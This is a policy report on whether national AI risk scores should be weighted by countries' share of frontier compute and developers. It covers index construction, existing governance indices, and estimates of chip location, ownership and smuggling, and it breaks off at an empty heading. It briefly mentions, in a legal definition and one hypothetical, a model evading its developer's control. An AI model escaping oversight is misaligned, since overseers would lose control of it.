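# Weighting national AI risk scores by frontier compute and developer presence

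## What does a national AI risk score measure, and what does weighting change?

A national AI risk score is a single number, usually between 0 and 100, that sums up how a country stands in relation to the dangers of artificial intelligence. Several organisations publish such scores, mostly within broader indices of AI governance, and usually rank countries from best to worst. The scores can be averaged to give a figure for the whole world.

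Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing power are still concentrated in a small number of countries. One possible response is to weight national AI risk scores so that a country counts for more if it hosts a larger share of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models yet trained and the computers behind them. Whether that makes sense depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and indices are often vague about this.

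### Building a composite index

A composite index combines several indicators into one number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the work into ten steps, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. Much of this work is filling gaps in the data, looking for indicators that duplicate each other, and testing whether the results hold under different assumptions. To calculate the number, the builder scores each indicator, puts the scores on a common scale, gives each one an indicator weight, and adds up the weighted scores.

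Imagine an index with three indicators: whether the law obliges AI developers to report serious incidents, whether an outside body must test a new model before its release, and how many technical staff the national regulator employs. The index's builder can score each of the first two as 100 for yes, 50 for partly and 0 for no. A common method for the staff count is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value found in any country and divides by the range between lowest and highest. If staff numbers run from 0 to 200, a country that employs 50 gets 25 points out of 100. If that country also has a full reporting law (100) and a partial testing rule (50), its score with equal indicator weights is 58. With the same laws and staffing, its score rises to 69 if the reporting law gets half the weight, or falls to 50 if staffing does, with the remaining weight split equally in each case.

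Under min-max scaling, an outlier elsewhere can lower a country's score, again without any change in the country itself. If another country hires 1,000 technical staff, the range widens, the 50 employees now score 5 points, and the equal-weight score drops from 58 to 52. The OECD warns about such outliers for this reason.

The OECD says that indicator weights "are essentially value judgements", whatever method is used to choose them. Most composite indices weight every indicator equally, which can disguise the lack of any better basis for the weights. Equal weighting can also unintentionally favour topics that have more indicators. If an index has nine questions on privacy and one on biological weapons, privacy accounts for 90 per cent of the total weight.

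Adding scores together also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. In the example, full marks for incident reporting offset a thinly staffed regulator. An index builder who wants to limit this can multiply the three scores and take the cube root instead, which gives 50 rather than 58, and gives zero to any country with a zero on any question. So in practice an indicator's weight determines how much a gain on that indicator can offset a loss on another, though most people read it as a statement of importance.

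The OECD also advises index builders to divide any variable that depends on a country's size by a suitable measure of size, such as population or income, so that small and large countries can be compared fairly. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, the running example in the OECD's manual, counts patents per head. This is the right way to judge how inventive a country is, but it deliberately removes scale, which matters for some other questions.

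### Rules, exposure and contribution

The OECD manual warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". "AI risk" is easy to define badly, and a national score could measure at least three different things.

A national AI risk score could measure the quality of a country's rules. From here on, a governance score is a rating from 0 to 100 of how well a country's laws and institutions limit catastrophic AI risk, with higher being better. The governance gap is 100 minus that score. The evidence for such a rating tends to come from documents, which can make a country's governance look better than it is. Stanford HAI cautions that its count of national AI strategies records what governments have published, which is evidence of policy intent but not much evidence of how well the policies have been carried out.

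A national AI risk score could instead measure the danger that a country's people face. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets out the standard terms that disaster researchers use for this. A hazard is something that may cause harm, exposure is the people and property within its range, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage. A country with no AI industry may be highly vulnerable to a cyberattack by a model that a foreign company trained, if its hospitals and power grid run on old software and nobody has practised responding to a failure.

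A national AI risk score could instead measure the danger that a country's territory and companies pose to everyone else. We call this risk contribution and calculate it by combining a country's governance gap with its frontier share, which is its fraction of the world's frontier AI activity on some stated measure.

Only a measure of risk contribution needs to be weighted by frontier share, because the danger a country poses to others plainly depends on how much there is in the country to go wrong. The quality of a rule depends on what it would require of a developer and whether the authorities could enforce it, so it is the same whether five developers operate under the rule or none. Exposure depends on hospitals, grids and populations. The number of AI companies at home is a very poor guide to exposure, since the model that does the damage can run on another continent. If exposure scores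 need a country weight at all, population is the natural candidate.

Readers confuse the three. A low governance score for a country with no AI developers sounds like a warning about that country. It may be a fair warning about the country's laws, but it doesn't mean the country endangers anyone.

### The terms

Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass harm from a single event. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from one incident. In that incident, an advanced model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. For example, a model might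 coach someone through making a pathogen that then seriously injures 60 people. This definition is wider than ordinary usage because its threshold is low by the standards of people who worry about human extinction, and narrower because it excludes any risk from lawful activity of the federal government.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI is one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, also counts Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta among the best-resourced developers.

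Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 3,000 years to perform 10^26, and 10,000 such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would take about four months.

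The compute threshold is a legal convenience, and it doesn't always track capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June. California's legislators expected some drift between compute and capability, so from January 2027 the law has a state department recommend each year whether to update the definitions. This report uses the definition by capability and treats training compute as a rough and ageing proxy for it.

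Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are data, and like other data they can sit on a disk and travel over a network. Someone who copies the model weights of a system that took months to train can run it on suitable chips without repeating any of the training. (The word has nothing to do with the weights in an index, and "model weights" always carries its first word here to keep the two apart.)

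Custody is physical and legal control over the machines that store a copy of a model's weights. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project extends to several countries, including the United Arab Emirates. If OpenAI kept a copy of a model there, the United States would be the home state, where the developer has its headquarters, and the Emirates would be the host state, where the machines are located and local police could physically reach them. Custody would then be split, because the company would hold the passwords and the two governments would hold different kinds of power over it. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers the storage of a frontier model as well as its development, use and deployment, so the idea that a stored copy is itself a source of danger already has some basis in law.

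### Activity and control

The reasoning behind weighting comes from risk analysis, where it is much older than modern AI. Stanley Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separated a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which includes the likelihood that the source will actually deliver harm. They wrote the relation as a symbolic equation:

risk = hazard / safeguards

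More safeguards make the risk as small as one likes, though never zero. Where there is no hazard, on the other hand, there is nothing for the safeguards to do. A somewhat more explicit version runs:

expected harm = amount of hazardous activity × chance that a unit of activity goes wrong × damage when it does

Good governance mainly affects the middle term, and sometimes the last, for instance through emergency planning. Economists who study accident law similarly distinguish care, the precautions someone takes each time they do an activity, from activity level, how often they do it. A governance score measures care. A lax rule on training frontier models adds to expected harm only where someone trains, stores or runs them, or might soon do so.

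Air safety shows the difference between a rate and a total. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, carriers registered in Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, while those registered in North America had 1.68. But North American carriers had more accidents in total, 16 compared with 7, because they operated more than ten times as many flights.

Unlike an accident rate, which is a measured frequency, a governance gap is calculated from questionnaires and indicator weights, and nobody has shown that a gap of 80 goes with twice the chance of disaster that a gap of 40 does. Kaplan and Garrick also thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, since that treats a remote chance of an enormous loss as equal to a high chance of a small one. They defined risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and damage, and thought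 a single number was "not a big enough concept" to convey it. A risk contribution is a single number that can help show where expected harm is concentrated, but two countries with the same figure may threaten the world in quite different ways.

### Two kinds of weight, two kinds of result

An indicator weight sets how much one question or category counts within a country's score, so changing it changes the scores and usually the order of the countries. A country weight sets how much one country counts in a global figure or in a ranking of contributions to risk. Changing a country weight does not change that country's governance score, so a country that scores 70 still scores 70 even if it makes up a third of the global figure.

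Any single world figure requires country weights. Even a plain average of 190 countries gives each one a weight of about half of one per cent. The OECD likewise notes that equal weighting of indicators "does not mean 'no weights'". The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. A plain average of IATA's eight regional accident rates is about 2.1 per million flights, but the actual world rate, which weights each region by its number of flights, was 1.32. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes the average region and the second describes the average flight, which is presumably what matters to a passenger.

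A ranking by governance score needs no country weights, because each country is scored on its own. Frontier share affects the order only when countries are ranked by risk contribution instead of quality of governance. The order can then reverse completely, as it does for Africa and North America when one counts accidents instead of accident rates. There are several ways to combine governance scores with frontier share, and they give different results. An index can also keep the two quantities separate. The nuclear security index of NTI, a non-profit organisation, puts amounts of material and numbers of sites in their own category and ranks the countries that hold weapons-usable material separately from those with little or none.

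Even a country's frontier share can reasonably be measured in more than one way. Looking ahead to 2026, Epoch AI judged that the leading frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. A country could therefore host many AI chips but no frontier developer, or be home to a developer whose chips are mostly abroad. Its weight would depend heavily on whether the score counted chips or developers.

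## What goes wrong when every country counts the same?

Four prominent indices rate how well countries govern AI or how ready they are to use it. Each covers between 40 and 195 countries, and none gives any country more weight than another. Where frontier activity affects a country's score, it usually raises the score.

### How existing indices treat frontier AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition came out in 2026, has no category for frontier AI. A South African think tank publishes the index, which covers 135 countries with a local expert in each. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the experts gathered evidence on laws and policies, whether governments carry them out, and the work of civil society. The index's five themes are linked to human rights and include labour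 and the use of AI in public services. Norway ranks first with 74.66 points out of 100, and the rest of the top ten is also European. The United States scores 53.34, less than two points ahead of Kyrgyzstan, and China scores 43.58.

The *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oxford Insights, rates 195 countries on how able their governments are to use AI to benefit the public. Computing capacity and a mature AI industry both raise a country's score. The United States ranks first and China eighth, though Iida and colleagues think a complete picture would put China higher. Counting computing capacity and industry makes sense in a readiness index, because a government with chips and engineers at home can do more with AI. It also has more to regulate, which a readiness index has little reason to measure. Oxford Insights expects a clearer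 division between "model makers", the few nations able to build cutting-edge AI, and "model takers", which have to manage its effects. Weighting by frontier share would rely on much the same division.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) comes closest to the subject of catastrophic risk. It covers 40 countries and puts the United States first with 76.0, the United Kingdom second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. One of its six pillars concerns existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Government planning makes up 60 per cent of that pillar, and the index found none in any country. The other 40 per cent comes from grades that the non-profit Future of Life Institute gave AI companies for their plans on existential safety. Anthropic got a D+, OpenAI a D-, and xAI and Meta an F each. The United Kingdom gets Google DeepMind's D, although the company's parent is American,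 and China gets Zhipu AI's F. Frontier developers therefore affect this index only through the quality of their plans, and the amount of frontier AI that a country hosts makes no difference.

### AGILE and the idea of keeping pace

The fourth index, AGILE, comes from the same research group in Beijing and also covers 40 countries. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". This is the closest of the four indices' ideas to weighting, because if a country's rules should keep pace with its AI industry, a weak law in the United States is a bigger failing than the same law in Peru.

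But Zeng and colleagues never calculate how well a country's governance matches its AI development. They average its scores on four pillars (AI development, the general environment for governance, laws and other instruments, and effectiveness), so more development raises the total. Suppose two countries do equally well on environment and effectiveness, but one scores 90 for development and 50 for instruments, while the other scores 50 for development and 90 for instruments. If governance should match development, the first country has a problem because its rules lag behind its industry, yet both countries get the same index score.

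Frontier activity enters the development pillar through the number of large-scale AI systems a country has produced, its data centres and its supercomputing power. The successive averages give large-scale systems a nominal weight of about 2.1 per cent of the total score, and a comprehensive national AI law about 1.2 per cent. The effective weights may differ because some scores are rescaled, but by the nominal weights a country can gain more from building large models than from passing a law to govern them. Zeng and colleagues also average each country's total with its ratio to population or GDP, which removes some of the scale that matters for risk.

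Zeng and colleagues do include one item that counts against countries with a lot of AI, which takes points off for recorded AI incidents. The United States accounted for 27 per cent of these incidents in 2024. The most common kinds concern digital security, human rights and privacy, so the count is a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

Zeng and colleagues also sort the countries into four groups. The "Governance Shortfallers" are countries where AI has advanced faster than the rules, the mismatch that the principle warns about. Their examples are Ireland, Israel and New Zealand, but none of the developers that Epoch AI counts among the best-resourced is based in those countries. The United States and China are both "All-round Leaders". But the United States fell from first place to second in 2025, behind China, mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal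 of an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The scoring rules leave out state and provincial laws, so California's law on frontier developers would add nothing to the American score for legislation, even though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

### A world of 40 countries

A worked example with invented scores shows how much depends on the country weights. In a world of 40 countries, the United States has a governance score of 40, China has 50, and the other 38 countries have 70 each. The plain average, in which every country counts for 2.5 per cent, is 68.75. Now give the United States a country weight of 72 per cent and China 10 per cent, and let the other 38 share the remaining 18 per cent. (The 72 and 10 per cent are estimates of real frontier shares, whose source the next section explains.) The weighted average is much lower:

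0.72 × 40 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.18 × 70 = 46.4

The two averages also respond very differently when countries change their rules.

| Change from the starting scores | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68.75 | 46.4 |
| The United States gains 10 points | 69.00 (+0.25) | 53.6 (+7.2) |
| China gains 10 points | 69.00 (+0.25) | 47.4 (+1.0) |
| All 38 others gain 10 points | 78.25 (+9.5) | 48.2 (+1.8) |
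| All 38 others reach 100 | 97.25 (+28.5) | 51.8 (+5.4) |
| The United States loses 20 points and all 38 others gain 1 | 69.20 (+0.45) | 32.2 (−14.2) |

If all 38 other countries reached a perfect 100, 82 per cent of frontier AI would still be in countries that score 40 or 50, but the plain average would be 97.25, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the world had nearly solved the problem. In the last row, rules get much worse in the country with most of the frontier AI and very slightly better everywhere else, so the plain average rises while the weighted average falls.

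With the scores that indices have published, a plain average tends to make the world look less safe than it is. The 40 scores in the *Global Index for AI Safety* have a plain average of 34.3. The country weights from the example raise it to 67.8, because the United States and China have two of the three highest scores. The same weights would raise the average on the Global Index on Responsible AI from roughly 35 to roughly 49.

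It is hard to believe that the world was two-thirds of the way to governing AI safely in February 2025, especially when the same index found no government planning for existential risk. Weighting carries any flaw in the American score into the world figure. With a country weight of 72 per cent, a 10-point error in the American score moves the world figure by 7.2 points. If the score also rises with frontier activity, as it does in AGILE, that activity is counted twice, once as a merit in the score and again in the weight. Weighting therefore needs a governance score that measures only governance, and most of these indices don't supply one.

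### Do rankings change what governments do?

These problems matter in practice if governments pay attention to indices. There is fairly good evidence that they do, although most of it comes from other fields.

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that sorts countries into tiers by how well they fight human trafficking. In 2004 it added a watch list for countries close to the bottom tier. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) used these reports to test whether monitoring and rating countries can lead them to change their laws. It looked at whether each country had criminalised all forms of trafficking, for labour as well as for sex, with minimum sentences of three to five years. Fewer than 10 per cent of states had criminalised trafficking in their domestic law when the US started monitoring, and about 70 per cent had by the time the paper was written.

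Such laws might have spread anyway, since a United Nations protocol of 2000 also required them. To separate the effects, Kelley and Simmons used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate, for each year from 2000 to 2011, what made countries that had not yet criminalised trafficking more likely to do so. After allowing for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, the laws of nearby countries and ratification of the protocol, they found that countries in the report were about 3.6 to 3.9 times more likely to criminalise trafficking in any given year than countries outside it. Countries on the watch list were also more likely to do so.

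Kelley and Simmons checked whether American officials had picked countries that were about to pass a law anyway. The best predictors of a country's entry into the report were how much information was available about it and how serious its trafficking problem was. The countries with poor ratings tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made reform harder. Kelley and Simmons still concede that their analysis "cannot establish causality definitively". Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it, and the US government is an unusual publisher of rankings. Unlike a research institute, it can cut aid to countries with bad ratings, though it has rarely done so since gaining that power in 2004.

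The World Bank's former Ease of Doing Business index is a second case. World Bank staff had seen the appeal of a single rank as early as 2005: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that the country should be in the top ten by 2010. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments chose their reforms strategically to climb the table. Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied the information given to professional investors, and the ranking affected how these investors judged opportunities. Governments therefore have a practical reason, besides pride, to care about their rank.

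*Introduction* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) attributes the influence of such indicators mainly to repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. AI indices compare countries repeatedly, and they do attract attention. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the country's rise to 49th place out of 195 in an early version of the readiness index. EWMI's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)* credits the first edition of that index with informing AI policy in Kenya and Colombia, though EWMI is a partner in the project and has an interest in its success. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* shows a Nigerian civil society group using the second edition to draw attention to its own demands. These anecdotes are much weaker evidence than the trafficking study, but they all come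 from countries that are not home to a frontier developer.

### Where the pressure lands

If AI rankings work like the trafficking report, they put the most pressure on countries near the bottom. In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the bottom four are Peru with 15.8, Belgium with 17.1, Hungary with 19.0 and Denmark with 19.1. A Danish minister who wanted a higher rank could found a national AI safety institute, since the index has a pillar for those. The institute might do useful work, but it would have no frontier developer in Denmark to inspect. The US ranks first, so its government can cite the result without changing anything.

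An unweighted ranking can put pressure on the right countries, but only by luck. In the invented example, the United States comes last and China second to last, so the pressure would fall on the two countries that matter most for catastrophic risk, even though frontier share played no part in the ranking. Suppose the American score rises from 40 to 75. The United States is now first, five points ahead of the 38 others, and nobody is likely to press it for more. Its governance gap is 25, and on the simplest formula, which multiplies the gap by the frontier share, its risk contribution is 18. The 38 others have a gap of 30 and a combined risk contribution of 5.4. The United States would therefore be the best-governed country and still contribute more than three times as much risk as those 38 combined.

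A plain world average misdirects people in a similar way. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 39 African countries, which account for 29 per cent of the weight in a plain average of its 135 scores, while the United States accounts for 0.7 per cent. A foundation that wanted to raise the average as cheaply as possible would pay for lawyers to draft AI strategies in Africa. That might be a very good use of its money, but for reasons that have little to do with frontier models.

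Neither the trafficking study nor the World Bank study shows whether a low rank would affect the United States or China. In the first, the most powerful country in the world was rating the others, and the World Bank's influence was greatest in emerging markets. China led an effort to have the World Bank remove the ranks from its report, which hints that large states care about them. Kelley and Simmons treat such resistance as a sign that a ranking has influence. But trying to abolish a ranking is very different from passing a law in response to it, and may be the more likely response from a country powerful enough to try. So the case for directing pressure at the largest hosts of frontier AI rests more on how much a change there would be worth than on evidence that a low rank would bring it about.

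### The case for equal treatment

There are good reasons to count every country the same, and the oldest is legal. States are equals in international law whatever their size, and each has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. An index that gives one country 72 per cent of the weight looks like a poor fit for the United Nations, where index publishers seek an audience. The Global Center on AI Governance, for example, planned to launch the second edition of its index alongside a United Nations meeting on AI. Equal treatment also has a practical advantage. Kelley and Simmons point out that monitoring is easier to accept when it applies to all similar countries, because no government can then complain of being singled out.

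Still, sovereign equality does not require risk scores to weight every country the same. The United Nations gives every member one vote but charges them very different dues, based largely on the size of their economies, and the members that pay less are not considered less sovereign. Equal standing means that each state has the same right to speak and vote, but how much dangerous activity goes on in its territory is a question of fact.

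The argument from rights is stronger. If a government's software wrongly cuts off someone's welfare payments, that person depends on their own country's courts and regulators, wherever the developer trained the model. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and only 18 per cent of the countries require public disclosure of government algorithmic systems. These are the facts that matter to people in Benin or Uruguay, and it would be absurd for an index to give them almost no weight because Benin has no frontier developer.

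This argument supports scoring every country with the same care and ranking them all on the same terms. It gives weaker support to an unweighted world average, because population is the natural weight when the question is how well the law protects people.

Equal weighting also has the advantage of simplicity, since anyone with a spreadsheet can check a plain average. Weighting by frontier share adds a number that rests on estimates, changes from year to year and depends on whether one counts chips or developers. A government that dislikes the result can then attack the weights instead of fixing its laws. A publisher with a political motive could also pick the measure that makes its own country look better, which matters because one of the field's main indices comes from Chinese research institutions with Chinese state funding. But a plain average also assigns weights to countries, and for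 catastrophic risk, equal weights are much further from the truth than any reasonable estimate of frontier share. The simplest solution is to publish both averages alongside the weights.

The worry about a built-in focus on two powers is harder to answer, because it also applies to catastrophic risk. The United States and China hold 82 per cent of the weight, so they largely determine the world figure. Each of the other 38 countries counts for less than half of one per cent, so a government could spend years building a good regulator without visibly changing that figure. One American election could swing the world figure further than reforms in all the other countries combined. The weights would also reflect past conditions, and a country with almost no weight this year might host a very large data centre in two years. Some would go further and object that a single careless host country could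 cause a catastrophe however small its share. That objection needs separate treatment.

The weighted figure's focus on two powers is partly accurate. If most frontier AI is in one country, an election there probably changes the world's risk more than a new regulator in a small state does, and a figure that hid this would be worse. But if people saw only the weighted figure, small countries would have no reason to take part. Readers would also lose sight of how rules spread from one country to another, which may matter a great deal for how well the world copes if frontier AI spreads too.

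### When equal treatment is right

Equal weighting suits any comparison of a country with its peers or its own past. A ministry that wants to know which laws its country lacks should look at the country's scores on individual questions, and US computing power has no bearing on those. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* argues that AGILE's real value is in revealing such gaps rather than in ranking countries. The *Global Index for AI Safety* also says it does not aim to sort countries into "paragons or laggards", although it ranks all 40.

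Counting every country equally is also right for measuring how far a rule has spread. The Global Center on AI Governance counts 49 countries with rules or policies on AI-facilitated misinformation and violence, and 55 with rules or policies on children's rights in AI. Each country's rules or policies reflect a decision by one government, so each country should count once. Equal counting also suits research into why governments act. Kelley and Simmons counted Chile and Australia as one country each because they wanted to know what leads a government to pass a law, and a small country's government can show this as well as a large one's.

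None of this helps someone judge how well the world is protected against a disaster caused by a frontier model, or decide which government to lobby first with a limited budget. In the invented example, a 10-point reform in any of the 38 other countries raises the plain average as much as a 10-point reform in the United States. Weighting countries by frontier share makes the American reform count about 150 times as much.

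## Which countries host frontier AI, and how can their share be measured?

The United States hosts most of the world's frontier AI, and China comes second on most measures. The size of the American lead varies by measure, and on one the United States does not lead. China's share ranges from zero to just over half, and the United Kingdom's from zero to about a quarter.

An index could plausibly use any of four measures: the AI chips in a country, the AI chips its companies own, the training compute behind its developers' models, or the number of frontier developers based there. None was designed for weighting a risk score, and each has different flaws.

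### Chips in a country

The 72 and 10 per cent in the example of 40 countries are the shares of the world's AI computing power that have ended up in the United States and China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI published them in October 2026 and based them on customs records, adding data on domestic production to include the chips that China makes itself. Customs records are useful because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. Nearly every chip therefore crosses a border before anyone can use it.

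Raw trade statistics would give a very different answer. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) infers that the United States imports about 15 per cent of the world's chips, yet the country reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3 per cent of the world total. This is probably because many chips arrive inside servers and other finished goods, which customs officers file under a different heading. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the largest importer of processors in 2023, because traders there re-export them. Sales figures have a similar problem. Singapore accounts for a large share of Nvidia's revenue, but the Taipei Times (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia and Singaporean officials, many customers use Singapore only as a billing address and few chips go there.

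Two countries can also record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Estimates of where chips end up depend on which records researchers trust and how well they trace goods through trading hubs.

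The other way to locate chips is to list the places that use them. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 large clusters of AI chips from company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and web searches. They included only clusters that had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading cluster when they started up. They looked up the number and type of chips in each cluster, its owner and its location, then added up the theoretical performance by country. The United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China 15 per cent. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gave the same shares for May 2025. According to Pilz and colleagues, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, play marginal roles.

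The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but that depends on which owners announce their clusters. Google says very little about where it installs the chips it designs, so the dataset includes few of them. Chinese owners can be secretive too, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

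Counting data centres would be worse, because it ignores their size. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, but only a minority are enormous. A count would treat Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia as equal to SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

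### Chips that a country's companies own

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the AI chips supplied by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It starts with estimates of how many chips each company has supplied, then divides them among buyers using financial reports, capital spending, analysts' estimates and what is known about large data centres. It counts the chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The conversion uses each chip's maximum rated speed, so a million chips rated at 2.3 times the speed of an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than their ratings suggest.

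By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about a quarter of them, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent. xAI owned another 3 per cent or so, and Epoch AI thinks that CoreWeave, a smaller American cloud company, probably owned more than xAI. Together these would bring the American share to at least 77 per cent. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

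Epoch AI uses "ownership" informally to mean control of the chips. When a developer rents computing power from a cloud company, the chips count as the cloud company's. By this measure, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, although they are among the largest users. This has little effect on the national figures when the developer and the cloud company are both American, but it distorts them a good deal when a Chinese company rents from a foreign one, since those chips don't count as Chinese.

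The figures are also of little use for smaller countries. Projects supported by governments outside the United States made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI does not break them down by country, and companies seem to own most of them anyway. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) gives one clue, reporting that in November 2025 the US government allowed G42, an Emirati company, and HUMAIN, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. If a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, a full order would give each company roughly 0.4 per cent of the chips bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

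### Smuggled chips

The 5 per cent for China leaves out chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more computing power than legal ones.

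The estimate combines two methods. The first is based on chips leaving the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of that total. Epoch AI lowers the figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

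The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives about 700,000 chips.

The two results are fairly close, which is encouraging, but both methods rely on the same small body of journalism, and some chips may appear in both. The most important number, the share of smuggling that the authorities and the press have detected, is also close to a guess. Epoch AI assumes it is about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but 10 or 80 per cent would be hard to rule out. An earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's range.

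Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's count of about 466,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher because it is measured in H100-equivalents, and many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100. Tavenner also discusses location verification, a set of techniques that could let regulators check where a chip is. If it worked, it would improve both the statistics and enforcement.

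### Why the estimates for China differ

China's share is 15 per cent in the cluster data, 10 per cent in the customs data and just over 5 per cent in the ownership data, but these figures are more consistent than they seem.

Smuggling explains most of the gap between 5 and 10 per cent. Just over 5 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is a little more than a million. Adding 660,000 for smuggled chips brings China to about 9 per cent, or 7 to 14 per cent across Epoch AI's range. Customs records probably include some of the smuggled chips, since China recorded those servers from Malaysia.

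The 15 per cent figure is older and comes from a small sample. Pilz and colleagues counted clusters built before 2019 as well as recent ones, and China's share has fallen over time as American companies have bought chips faster. The dataset also undercounts Google's chips, which inflates everyone else's share. If it had missed Google entirely, and Google had a quarter of the world's computing power, all of it in the United States, China's 15 per cent of the sample would be about 11 per cent of the whole. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows that one secretive American company could account for most of the difference.

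A sensible central figure for China's share of chips, counted by location, is 10 per cent, though a careful index would show a range of perhaps 7 to 14 per cent. The American share, counted the same way, varies less, from 72 to 75 per cent.

### Training compute

A country with many chips might use none of them to train advanced models. Training compute is a closer measure of frontier development because it counts only the operations used to train models. Epoch AI estimates training compute for each model it considers notable, and Stanford HAI describes the method. If the developer has not published the figure, researchers multiply the speed of the hardware by how long it ran, or calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. When neither is possible, they infer the figure from the model's benchmark scores.

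In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up these estimates by country for each year, dividing models with developers in several countries among those countries. In data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. All other countries, including France, South Korea and the United Kingdom, make up the rest.

The split between the two leaders is much less certain. Stanford HAI finds that American models take more compute than Chinese ones but cannot fully confirm this for recent years, because American developers have stopped reporting the figure. A few of the largest models make up most of each country's total, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute those models used. Inferring compute from benchmark results is especially risky here, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a strong model would get credit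 for compute it never used.

Training compute also leaves out most of what frontier developers do with their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs, and about half of its total compute in 2025 to serve users. If a model escaped its developer's control during an internal experiment, the compute involved might never appear in a total for published models.

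### Counting developers

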